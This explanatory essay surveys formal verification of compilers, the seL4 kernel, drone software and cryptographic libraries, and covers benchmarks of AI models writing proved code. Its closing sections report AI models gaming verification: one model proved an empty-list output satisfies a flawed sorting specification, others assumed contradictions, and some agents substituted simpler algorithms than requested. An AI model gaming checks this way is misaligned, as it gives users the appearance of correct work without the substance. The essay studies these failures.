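A compiler can be proved correct once, for every program it will ever translate. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, did this for CompCert, which translates a large subset of C. In his notation, the theorem is:

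*For all S, C and B ∉ Wrong: if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B.*

S is the source program, C is the compiled program, and S ⇓ B means S runs with behaviour B. A behaviour records whether the program ends and what inputs and outputs it exchanges with the outside world. "Wrong" is the set of behaviours in which a program does something undefined, such as reading past the end of a list. The theorem is that if CompCert accepts a program that does nothing undefined, the compiled version behaves exactly as the source does.

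CompCert's correctness theorem allows it to reject a program, and Leroy notes that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem. CompCert also preserves the programmer's mistakes. Leroy's model of C defines the result when a signed sum overflows, so CompCert would faithfully translate the faulty midpoint line, including the overflow.

The compiler works in 14 steps, and Leroy's team could prove most of them separately. For some steps, unproved code performs the step and a proved checker compares the result with the original. CompCert took about three person-years, far less than seL4. Fisher and colleagues suggest this is because correct compilation, unlike correct kernel behaviour, is easy to define in a sentence, and because a kernel's parts depend on each other too much to be proved one by one. The first version of CompCert left some parts unproved, including the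 final assembly and linking, and the code that reads and simplifies C programs.

### Ordinary compilers under the same tests

Those unproved parts made a direct comparison possible. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result under the rules of C. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results of running the compiled versions. If one result differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably at fault.

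Over three years they reported 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code at some point. For example, CompCert compiled a function containing the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)` so that the function returned "false", although the right side can only be 0 or 1.

This bug and five similar ones were in CompCert's unproved front end. Two more came from its model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a size limit on a number inside an instruction. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the resulting code. Csmith found bugs in the optimising middle part of every other compiler it tested, but none in CompCert's. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end, Csmith found no further wrong code in six years of processor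 time.

Csmith's tests found bugs in unproved parts of CompCert but none in the proved steps. This is unusually good evidence for the value of proof, because the skill of CompCert's developers can't easily explain the difference. CompCert optimises less than its rivals, which gives it fewer opportunities for error, but this is only part of the explanation, since Csmith still found 4 bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM with optimisation switched off. The test programs contained no floating-point numbers, recursion or strings, and the tests didn't simulate an attacker studying the compiler for weaknesses.

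CompCert is now used to compile control software for nuclear safety systems, as *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes. The engineers strictly avoid its unproved extensions, but they still have to trust its models of C and of the processor. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) identifies these models as places where an error could lead to wrong code.

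### HACMS: a quadcopter and a helicopter

HACMS tested its proofs against human attackers. Its threat model assumed that they had no physical access to the vehicle but knew everything about its design, including all the source code. The programme also assumed that the hardware was correct.

A red team of professional penetration testers first had six weeks with each of the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They connected to a commercial quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. They also broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots or fly without them, and reached its flight-control computer. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks.

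The defenders then rebuilt the quadcopter with a new processor and a new operating system, and rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. Few of those lines had a proof as strong as seL4's. The defenders wrote much of the code, including flight control and communication with the ground, in a new language called Ivory, which rules out memory errors by design. For the quadcopter as a whole they proved three properties:

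- Its software is memory-safe.
- It discards every message that is malformed or that does not come from an authenticated sender.
- If a valid message reaches the quadcopter, the motor controller eventually acts on it.

The red team had another six weeks, with the source code and design documents, to disrupt the new quadcopter by radio. They failed.

In the next round, the defenders dealt with a more common situation, in which nobody can replace all the old software. The quadcopter's mission computer now ran seL4 with two partitions. One held the security-critical code, including all communication with the ground, and the other held Linux and an unverified camera application. Boeing set up the helicopter similarly.

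After failing to break in remotely, the red team received administrator access to the Linux partition and could run any code there. In six weeks, they did not escape the partition or disrupt the vehicles' operation. During a test flight of the quadcopter, they destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. DARPA repeated the attack on the helicopter in flight with two test pilots on board, and the red team again did not escape the partition.

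In the last phase, the defenders replaced part of the helicopter's flight-control software and added a formally verified monitor to keep the helicopter inside a permitted area. They showed that neither a malicious maintenance worker nor a camera with preinstalled malware could make it leave that area.

### How far HACMS generalises

The result is much more persuasive because professional attackers, given six weeks and the source code, had taken over the original vehicles before the rebuild. Their later failure was therefore not due to a lack of skill or time.

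However, the defenders changed many things at once. Fisher and colleagues describe the original quadcopter as having no security, and authentication might have stopped the first hijacking even without a proof. The test inside the Linux partition comes closer to measuring what seL4 contributed. But HACMS didn't test a vehicle with the same partitions and a good unproved kernel, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from the proof rather than the partitions. The compiler study better isolates the effect of the proof, although its tests were less like an attack.

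The vehicles were also favourable cases. A quadcopter needs to accept only a small set of commands, which its designers can list and check, whereas an office computer has to open documents and websites from strangers.

Gernot Heiser (2021), who leads the seL4 research, reported that hackers at the DEF CON security conference had also failed to break into the quadcopter. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) presents an attack model as a threat to drones built with the HACMS approach. The red team and the DEF CON hackers worked before AI systems became strong attackers. HACMS shows that a well-chosen boundary can hold for six weeks against capable people who know the design. It gives no probability that the boundary will hold for ten years, and its rules excluded attacks on the hardware.

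### Hardware and time

seL4's proofs depend on several assumptions about hardware. For example, a processor keeps recently used address translations in a small store called the TLB, and the kernel has to clear entries that have gone out of date. The original proof treated the kernel's memory as simple and consistent, and an informal argument covered the TLB. Trustworthy Systems is working on a full model and calls it a "hitherto-unsolved problem".

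A larger gap is that the model behind the confidentiality theorem, like the ARM processor model that Murray and van Oorschot discuss, does not represent time. Suppose that programs A and B take turns on one processor and share its cache, a small, fast memory. B fills the cache with its own data and waits. When A runs, it displaces some of that data, and which data it displaces may depend on a secret key. B then times its own reads. The slow reads show which parts of the cache A used, so B can learn something about the key without breaking any rule that the kernel enforces.

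Spectre, a family of processor flaws made public in 2018, makes such leaks worse. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces of the data it touched remain in the cache. An attacker can steer the guesses so that the processor briefly handles a secret the program itself would never have used, and then recover the secret by timing. The model behind seL4's proofs covers only the instructions that the program actually reaches, so it omits these discarded steps.

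Heiser's group calls its answer "time protection". The kernel gives each security domain (a program or group of programs) its own part of the shared cache. When it switches between domains, it resets any shared hardware state that cannot be divided and makes every switch take the same time. A proof would need to show that one domain's timing cannot depend on anything another domain has left behind. It could do this without predicting how long each instruction takes, which manufacturers rarely document. The method works only if the processor lets the kernel divide or reset all the hardware state that domains share. Trustworthy Systems has evaluated these mechanisms, but the formal work on their correctness is still under way.

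*Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor's circuit design obeys a leakage contract, a precise statement of what each instruction may reveal to an observer. Programmers can then prove that their code never exposes secrets in those ways. The contract covers a fragment of the RISC-V instruction set in about 700 lines, and the researchers have extended the work to branch predictors, which guess which instructions will run next. Users no longer have to trust the processor design, but they still have to trust the model of the memory system.

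The original seL4 proof also did not cover how quickly the kernel responds, only that every request to it eventually returns. When the team later calculated the worst case, they found delays of around one second, far too long for many control systems. They had to redesign parts of the kernel, and proving the new scheduler correct took nine person-months.

### The applications above

seL4's theorem holds whatever the programs above the kernel do, so it cannot establish that they do anything useful or safe. If a program has permission to open a valve and a bug makes it send "open" instead of "close", seL4 will deliver the command as sent. An attacker who takes over the program gains the same permission. This is why the red team could destroy the camera application without contradicting the proof.

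The proof therefore helps only if designers divide a system well. If Boeing had put the camera and the flight controls in the same partition, the kernel would have worked as proved and the red team could still have interfered with the flight. Anything that decides what other programs may do, such as a permission layer for AI agents on top of seL4, needs its own specification and proof.

The kernel's specification can be wrong too. In a forum thread about *The SeL4 Microkernel*, users discuss a case where seL4 overwrote part of a message it had just created. The specification allowed this, so the developers changed both the code and the proof. The users disagree about how serious the flaw was.

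### Where seL4 is used now

Most documented uses of seL4 and the HACMS tools are in defence and aerospace. DARPA reports applying the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. The aircraft-systems manufacturer Collins Aerospace (2025) presented an initial integration in which seL4 isolates virtual machines without changes to the existing source code. This is a step towards adoption, but it doesn't show that the system is in regular service.

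Potential users also have to check which version of seL4 the proofs cover. Trustworthy Systems is still verifying a multicore version, so the completed proofs don't cover a server that runs one copy of seL4 across all its cores. The group's list of current work also includes a new scheduler and time protection. AI-written proofs are not on the list, although seL4 seems a natural place to use them because each change requires so much routine re-proving.

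## Cryptographic code and secure connections

Proved cryptographic code already runs on ordinary computers, while most documented uses of seL4 are in defence and aerospace. Firefox and Linux contain code from HACL*, a library with machine-checked proofs, as Bhargavan reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026).

Cryptographic code is unusually well suited to machine-checked proofs because public standards define exactly what result each algorithm must give, so much of the specification exists before the proof work begins. Nearly everything else also relies on this code. TLS, the protocol behind "https" web addresses, also protects many software updates and traffic between companies' servers. Software that implements TLS or SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote computers, has to handle messages from anyone on the internet before identifying the sender.

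Many programs rely on the same few cryptographic libraries, so a mistake in one library can affect all the programs that use it. The Heartbleed bug, disclosed in 2014, let anyone read up to 64 kilobytes of a vulnerable web server's memory at a time, sometimes including the server's private key. In 2024 researchers found regreSSHion, a flaw in the most common SSH server that could let an attacker take full control of a machine without logging in.

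### What a secure connection depends on

In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that lets a client and a server agree on a secret number while an eavesdropper reads everything they send. Both sides know a prime number, here 23, and a base, here 5. The client picks a secret exponent, say 6, and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The server does the same with its own secret exponent, say 15, and sends 19. The client then raises 19 to the power 6, the server raises 8 to the power 15, and both again take the remainder after dividing by 23. Both get 2, because each has computed the remainder of 5⁹⁰.

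The eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, and can find the client's secret exponent, 6, by trying every possibility. With a suitable prime of several hundred digits, no published method for ordinary computers finds the exponent in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, but cryptographers assume so because decades of attempts to find one have failed. Proofs about protocols and programs rely on this hardness assumption.

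The protocol needs its own security argument even if the assumption is true. An attacker who can alter messages can pose as the server to the client and as the client to the server, agree on a separate secret with each, and read everything. The client and server must therefore confirm each other's identity. They must also reject certain values, such as 1, because if the attacker sends the client a 1, the shared secret is 1 whatever exponent the client chose.

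A parser has to turn incoming bytes into numbers and fields without relying on the lengths the sender states, which is roughly the mistake behind Heartbleed. Arithmetic must be correct on numbers far too long for one machine word, and a lost carry between two words may affect only one input in billions. The running time must also not depend on the secret, so constant-time code executes the same instructions and uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is.

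A library may have proofs about one of these layers and none about the others, so users learn very little from the phrase "formally verified" unless they know which layer it refers to.

### Project Everest

Project Everest, a collaboration between Microsoft Research, the French institute Inria and Carnegie Mellon University, tried to cover most of the layers.

HACL* contains the cryptographic algorithms. Researchers wrote most of it in a subset of F*, a programming language with a built-in proof system, and proved that the code is memory-safe and computes the same results as a short mathematical specification. The KaRaMeL tool then translates the code into C. Some algorithms also have faster assembly versions, written and proved correct with another tool, Vale. EverCrypt puts the C and assembly versions behind one interface and picks a version that suits the processor.

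EverParse generates parsers from an engineer's description of a message format, along with a proof that the code is memory-safe and accepts only messages in that format. miTLS implements TLS. According to ARIA, the miTLS proofs for TLS 1.3 cover the record layer, which encrypts the data, and a substantial part of the handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys.

The algorithms and parsers are used much more widely than miTLS. Firefox and Linux use HACL*, the Python programming language uses it for hash functions, and Microsoft uses EverParse in its Hyper-V virtualisation software. A hash function has a simple interface, so maintainers can replace an old version without changing much else. But a TLS server has to match competing servers in speed and in a long list of features, which ARIA regards as the unsolved part.

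Bhargavan, who worked on HACL* from the start, reports that in nine years the team twice found an error in a specification and had to change code and proofs. More often, users found errors in the unproved C, such as incorrect byte order on machines the team did not test. This unproved C comprises 1,800 lines added by KaRaMeL, little more than 1% of the code; the other 135,000 lines of C and assembly are produced from about 245,000 lines of F*. Bhargavan reports no mathematical errors in the proved algorithms.

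The proofs do not cover the compiled program. Users of the C version still have to trust F*, KaRaMeL and the C compiler. Bhargavan also warns that an optimising compiler can turn constant-time source code into code that branches on a secret.

### Three targets from ARIA

ARIA's call for proposals includes sketches of what a team might build next. One is a TLS 1.3 server that can replace an existing one. The attacker in its threat model controls the network completely and can read, change, drop or invent any message. For any sequence of network inputs, the proof would have to show that:

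- the server handles the input as the TLS standard prescribes, or rejects it
- malformed messages never cause a memory error
- the handshake and the record layer move only between states in the order that the standard allows
- the two sides settle on the strongest options that both support under the configured policy
- the application receives an authenticated session only after a valid handshake with an authenticated peer

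The fourth requirement addresses downgrade attacks. In the FREAK attack of 2015, for example, an attacker tricked browsers and servers into using deliberately weak keys left over from US export rules of the 1990s.

A full specification would also need to state that valid handshakes succeed, because a server that rejected every connection would meet all five requirements.

The sketch assumes that the cryptographic algorithms are correct, which HACL* and EverCrypt could justify, and that the usual hardness assumptions hold. Its proof does not cover the operating system, the hardware, side channels or the software that delivers network packets. It also assumes without proof that certificate validation, the check that a certificate belongs to the named website or user, always gives the correct result. If validation accepts a forged certificate, the proved software will still complete the handshake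 with an impostor.

ARIA's sketch for SSH assumes an attacker who has no account and can send arbitrary bytes to the server. The proof would cover the parser, the encrypted transport and the login procedure. It would also have to cover every possible order of concurrent events, including interruptions by the operating system. Otherwise it could miss timing errors like regreSSHion, in which the login timer could interrupt the server when the interrupting code was unsafe to run. The sketch also assumes that the operating-system kernel and the cryptographic algorithms are correct.

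The third sketch concerns WireGuard, a protocol for private networks that run over the internet. Researchers have already verified its handshake, so ARIA wants a proof about the software that controls which other devices each device may reach and supplies their keys. Only authorised devices should be able to discover a resource or connect to it, and this must stay true when an administrator adds a device, replaces a key or withdraws access. The proof would assume that identities are issued correctly, so it would offer little protection if a fraudster persuaded the help desk to issue a valid identity.

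### How KRACK got past a security proof

WPA2, for years the standard protection for Wi-Fi, starts each connection with a four-message handshake in which a device and an access point agree on a new session key. In 2005 researchers at Stanford published a proof, written by hand, that the handshake keeps this key secret and confirms both parties' identities. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to break the handshake despite this proof, using a key reinstallation attack known as KRACK.

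After receiving the third message, the device installs the key, sets a packet counter to its starting value and sends the fourth message. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it resends the third. The device then installs the same key again and resets the counter. An attacker within radio range can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

The reset is harmful because the device encrypts each packet by combining it, bit by bit, with a stream of random-looking bits K that depends only on the key and the counter. After a reset, two packets P₁ and P₂ use the same K. The attacker records C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Combining the two recordings cancels K:

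C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Anyone who can guess P₁, which is often easy because many packets have predictable contents, now has P₂ as well.

The attacker never learns the session key and never impersonates anyone in the handshake, so the properties that the Stanford researchers had proved still held. Their model had no step in which a device installs the key, so it could not represent the mistake of installing it twice.

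Machine-checking that proof would not have prevented the attack. A proof that a device's code follows the standard would not have prevented it either, because the standard itself allowed the key to be reinstalled. Windows and iOS were not vulnerable to this version of the attack because they violated the standard by ignoring the repeated third message. The fix was a small change that requires a device not to reset the counter when it receives a key it has already installed.

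### The attempts to verify Signal

KRACK exploited a step between the protocol researchers had analysed and the software that ran it. A proof connecting the two would need to include such steps, and two groups have tried to produce one for the messaging app Signal. Signal secures the messages of over 100 million people, according to De Moura (2026) in *Lean*.

Signal's protocol has unusually demanding goals. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals a phone's current keys cannot decrypt past messages. Post-compromise security means that a conversation becomes private again after such a theft, once the two phones have exchanged fresh keys. Signal has also added post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that researchers expect even quantum computers to find hard. Cryspen, a company Bhargavan co-founded, helped analyse Signal's new handshake, PQXDH, in 2023. According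 to *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025), Cryspen then worked on a later addition, SPQR, from the first design to the code.

Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation started with a low-level component. *Formally Verifying* describes the foundation's project to verify the Rust library that performs some of Signal's arithmetic. By November 2025, Tegmark was promising "the first ever formally verified messaging app" in *Provably Safe AI* (2025). In April 2026 the foundation, Signal and the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, announced Signal Shot, a public challenge to verify both Signal's protocol and its Rust code in Lean.

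The plan from Tegmark's foundation starts with two parallel stages. In one, researchers state what the protocols should guarantee against a defined attacker and prove that they do. In the other, the tool Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, where people and AI agents verify individual functions. A later stage would connect the protocol proofs to the functions. In June 2026, Lean FRO (2026) still called the whole project a "moonshot".

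Google DeepMind made that connection in November. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved forward secrecy, authentication, post-compromise security and handshake secrecy for libsignal, Signal's own implementation of its protocol. They describe these as the first proofs to link protocol-level guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation, so Signal Shot had evidently not completed its second stage by then.

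People guided one AI agent in writing the specifications. Other agents then searched for proofs without human help, and Lean's proof checker accepted or rejected each proof. The formal model describes AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that most phones use. Because the theorems are about machine code, users don't have to trust the Rust compiler or a translation from Rust into Lean like the one Signal Shot uses.

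The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. People still have to review those 26,000 lines, about three times the length of seL4's C code.

The project includes two kinds of protocol proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect, so that only someone with the key can decrypt a message, and shows that no sequence of messages gives an attacker access to the protected contents. A computational proof works with actual bits and an attacker of limited computing power, and shows that anyone who breaks the protocol could also solve a problem assumed to be hard. The computational proof is more realistic, but it still depends on that explicit assumption.

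Tegmark's phrase is still broader than what the theorems prove. Libsignal is one component of the app, and it does not include the screens, the stored messages or the phone's operating system. Malware can read messages from the screen without exploiting a flaw in the protocol. As with seL4, each change to the code also requires more proof work.

### Bugs in libraries described as formally verified

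Signal also uses libcrux, a Rust library from Cryspen that became the subject of a dispute in 2026. Libcrux combines HACL* code translated into Rust with new implementations of two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on a key and ML-DSA for digital signatures. A tool called hax translates the new Rust code into F*, where Cryspen proves properties of it.

Cryspen advertised libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance", according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026). The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who wrote that post, had found several bugs in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, eventually listed thirteen vulnerabilities, two of which others had found first. Nine were in code that had no proofs, and four were in specifications or proofs. The main ones were:

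| Error | Where it was | Was the running code wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong hash results on some ARM processors | unproved substitute for a missing processor instruction | yes |
| No check for an all-zero shared secret | hpke-rs, unproved | yes |
| Message counter returns to zero after 4.3 billion messages | hpke-rs, unproved | yes |
| Malformed message crashes the program | unproved wrapper around proved decryption code | yes |
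| Key generation discards 5 of 256 random bits | unproved wrapper around HACL* code | yes |
| Two departures from the standard in checking ML-DSA signatures | unproved part of libcrux | yes |
| Wrong rounding constant | ML-KEM specification | no |
| Missing conversion step in encryption | ML-KEM specification | no |
| Claim that 12-bit numbers fit into one bit | proof about ML-KEM | no |
| Wrong description of a multiplication | specification behind ML-DSA proofs | no |

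Some of the running errors were serious. The missing check lets an attacker force a secret that everyone knows, like sending a 1 in the small example above. The counter repeats old values when it returns to zero, which exposes messages in the same way as KRACK. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) confirms that the faulty hash code made libcrux produce wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures.

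Bhargavan replied on 12 February that the guarantees had always applied only to the proved modules, that the library was a pre-release, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He took responsibility for the hash error, which he had introduced in code that his newer ARM test machines never ran. Cryspen also published an advisory, reproduced in the GCVE (2026) database, that credits Kobeissi with reporting two of the problems.

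Kobeissi answered in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), where "CE Labs" is his name for Cryspen. One of the three errors described there is a wrong rounding constant. ML-KEM shortens numbers to d bits and later expands them. To expand x, it multiplies by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this rounding by adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before it divides. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down and is the constant for shortening. For d = 1 and x = 0, it therefore gave 1,664/2 = 832 instead of 0.

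Cryspen's Rust code used the right constant, but the specification used the wrong one. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the build settings made F* accept the proof connecting the two without checking it. Attempting a complete proof would have exposed the mistake, because F* could not have validly proved that two different functions are equal. This contradicts Kobeissi's argument that a complete proof would only have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition.

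The false claim about 12-bit numbers went undetected for a similar reason. The file containing it was on a list of slow proofs that the build skips by default, and Symbolic Software found nothing in the repository that ever enabled them. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the file as fully verified. This is hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's statement that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it.

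Bhargavan has a good case on the narrow question, because none of the thirteen is an error in running code for which F* had checked a proof of correctness. This matches the experience with CompCert. A tester who publishes as bshastry also compared libcrux's ML-KEM with other implementations in about ten million runs and found no differences. But Kobeissi is right that customers reading the status page could not tell a checked proof from a skipped one. He found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but judged that Amazon documented its limits and ran its proofs more consistently.

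Kobeissi then examined the translation by hax. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) presents five deliberately flawed or incomplete examples, three of which passed F*'s full check. In one, a line of code sets a bit that should be clear, and the next line tells F* to assume that the bit is clear, a contradiction from which F* can prove anything. Another example depends on overflow, as in the midpoint calculation. In the F* model, the program stops when a number grows too large, whereas in the released version of a Rust program the number normally wraps round and the program carries on.

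These are demonstrations, and Kobeissi did not find them in Cryspen's products. He also confirmed that hax gives real guarantees for simple arithmetic and fixed-length loops. He argues that the trusted computing base includes the translator and every assumption a programmer has written into the code. In the same post, he reports that Cryspen's TLS software accepted certificates from anyone. ARIA's TLS sketch would rely on a separate component to prevent this kind of failure.

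### When the mathematics fails

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are in "the underlying mathematics" but named no algorithms. They are withholding their methods and see no immediate threat to the public. The post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

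A proof of an implementation gives no protection against such a discovery. Suppose someone found a fast way to get from the 8 in the Diffie–Hellman example back to the 6, for numbers of any size. A proved program would go on sending exactly the number that the standard requires, and the attacker would compute the secret from it. Every theorem about the code would still be true. A computational proof of the protocol would also remain valid, because it shows only that the protocol is secure if the problem is hard. But the problem would no longer be hard, so the proof would no longer establish that the protocol is secure. Red teams who attack the code would find nothing wrong with it either.

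The remedy is to change the algorithm everywhere. The US, British and Australian governments have called for a faster transition, as Kovacs reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), and eight large technology companies backed the US guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Organisations will have to quickly install a lot of new code that has not had decades of use to expose its mistakes, and proofs can partly make up for that.

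Amazon's cryptographic library AWS-LC, which performs billions of operations a day, includes a partly proved version of ML-KEM. According to Kostic (2026), the tool CBMC proves that the C code is memory-safe and in some cases that its results are correct, while the proof assistant HOL Light proves that the hand-written assembly computes the right results. Proof also lets engineers use aggressive optimisations that they might otherwise consider too risky. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, by Kostic, Becker and colleagues, reports that such optimisations made ML-KEM between 2.08 and 2.78 times faster on Amazon's own processors. AWS-LC is the default cryptography for rustls, a widely used TLS library, so other companies' software benefits too.

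Proofs about protocols can also help during a long migration, when most servers will support both old and new algorithms and an attacker will try to push each connection back to the old ones. ARIA's fourth requirement for TLS rules out such downgrades, provided that the configured policy ranks the algorithms correctly. Signal's PQXDH combines an older key exchange with a post-quantum one. For a combination like this, researchers can try to prove that the result stays secret as long as either of the underlying mathematical problems is hard.

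The newer mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography could also prove to have weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system relied on. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) concludes that organisations should judge their readiness by how easily they can replace whichever algorithm they use now.

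AI-written proofs could make replacement much quicker. In November 2026, Verified Garbage (2026) introduced an experimental library that language models wrote entirely in assembly. It supports every algorithm in a popular Python cryptography package on six instruction sets, with Lean proofs that the code gives the right results and runs in constant time. If AI can produce such libraries routinely, proved code for a new standard could be ready long before most organisations are ready to install it.

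New code cannot repair all the damage from a broken algorithm. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they can keep until they can read them. The agency also warns that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

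## Code written from a formal specification, and whether the specification is right

A cryptographic standard defines what a correct program must compute. Most software has no such document, so somebody has to write a specification before anyone can prove the software correct. Given a formal specification, AI models can increasingly write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this "vericoding", as opposed to "vibe coding", in which a model writes a program from a description in ordinary language, without any proof.

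### Adding binary numbers

The vericoding benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification; Verus, which adds specifications and proofs to Rust; and Lean, the proof assistant from earlier sections.

One family of tasks is about binary arithmetic. Each number is a list of zeros and ones with the smallest digit first, so [1, 1] stands for 3 and [1, 0, 1] for 5. The specification gives the empty list the value 0 and defines the value of any longer list by its first digit x and the remaining digits:

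value(x, rest) = x + 2 · value(rest)

The model must write a function that takes two such lists, v and w, and returns a third with

value(add(v, w)) = value(v) + value(w)

For the two lists above, [0, 0, 0, 1] is a correct answer, since it stands for 8. The specification contains nothing about carrying digits. The model has to come up with a method and prove that it works for lists of any length.

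A script inserts the model's code and proof into the file and runs the verifier. If the verifier rejects them, the model receives the error messages and tries again. It gets five attempts for most tasks and ten for these. The script also blocks known ways of cheating, such as telling the verifier to assume something false.

### Why the rates differed by language

Nine models together solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. No single model did as well. The Lean figure excludes 4,006 tasks that the researchers counted separately because those tasks had weaker specifications.

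Dafny requires the least work from a model. An SMT solver, a program that settles many kinds of logical formula automatically, fills in the routine steps, and the model mainly supplies hints, such as a claim that stays true in every round of a loop. Dafny's integers also have no upper limit. Verus uses a solver too, but its executable code uses Rust's fixed-size integers, so the model must also prove that nothing overflows. In Lean, the model has to write the proof steps itself or name procedures that will find them. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models' training in Lean was mostly on mathematics. They also note that a person writing Lean gets constant feedback, whereas their models got it only a few times per task.

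Dafny is convenient, but its users have to trust the whole solver, whereas Lean users only have to trust a small program that checks each proof.

The tasks also differed between the languages. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *AlgoVeri* that a success in one language might be a simple check that a program stays within the bounds of a list, while a success in another required a full proof of correctness. They wrote specifications for 77 textbook algorithms, with the same meaning in all three languages.

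| Tasks solved | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, any of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini-3 Flash | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex | 43% | 12% | 12% |

Dafny still led when the tasks were identical, so the language matters. But the lower rates mostly reflect harder problems, such as keeping a search tree balanced, where the proof depends on a property of the whole data structure.

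Zhao and colleagues counted only programs that also passed a second check, in which a language model judged whether the program used the requested algorithm. Without that check, GPT-5.3 Codex's success rate in Lean would have been twice as high. Some of the rejected solutions were cheats that assumed a contradiction, and others met the specification with a simpler algorithm than the one requested.

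### Results in 2026

These rates are now out of date. CLEVER, a set of 161 small Lean problems in the vericoding benchmark, gives the clearest comparison. In 2025 the nine models together solved 8% of it. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave the same problems to AI agents that could use Lean while they worked. An agent running GPT-5.4 wrote and proved programs for 105 of the 161, or 65%.

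Most of the remaining failures were due to defects in CLEVER. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of its 161 specifications, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. The agent solved 72 (92%) of the 78 problems that had a sound specification and no other defect.

Whole code repositories are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) contains 43 Lean projects built from existing software, with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, running GPT-5.5 with 90 minutes per project, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. The unproved specifications tended to need a chain of intermediate theorems about the whole project, which the agent failed to find. In five of the runs that Ye and colleagues examined, an agent had replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that was easier to prove correct.

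Stronger models have appeared since August, and 90 minutes is a short time. Google DeepMind's 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal's code show that agents can already manage much larger projects.

### Specifications that accept useless programs

A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in order. A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no entries out of order. Requiring the output to be as long as the input helps little, because a program that returns a list of zeros would still pass. The usual remedy is to require that the output also be a permutation of the input, so that every value appears equally often in both. For a list of integers, exactly one output satisfies both requirements. A very slow sorting program still passes, because neither requirement limits running time.

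One model in the vericoding experiments exploited a gap of this kind. The task, which came from CLEVER, was to sort a list and remove repeats. The specification required the output to be in order and, for every number x:

*x is in the output if and only if x is in the input and appears exactly once in the output.*

If the output is empty, both halves of this statement are false for every x, so the whole statement is true. The model wrote a program that returns the empty list and proved it correct. Any ordered selection of the input's values without repeats would also have passed. The task's own example, [5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123], has six different values, so the specification accepts 2⁶ = 64 outputs for it, only one of which is right. Splitting the statement in two fixes it: a number is in the output if and only if it is in the input, and no number appears in the output twice.

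Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand. They judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language. In one bad translation, a function that should have split the input into lines returned the word "dummy" for every input.

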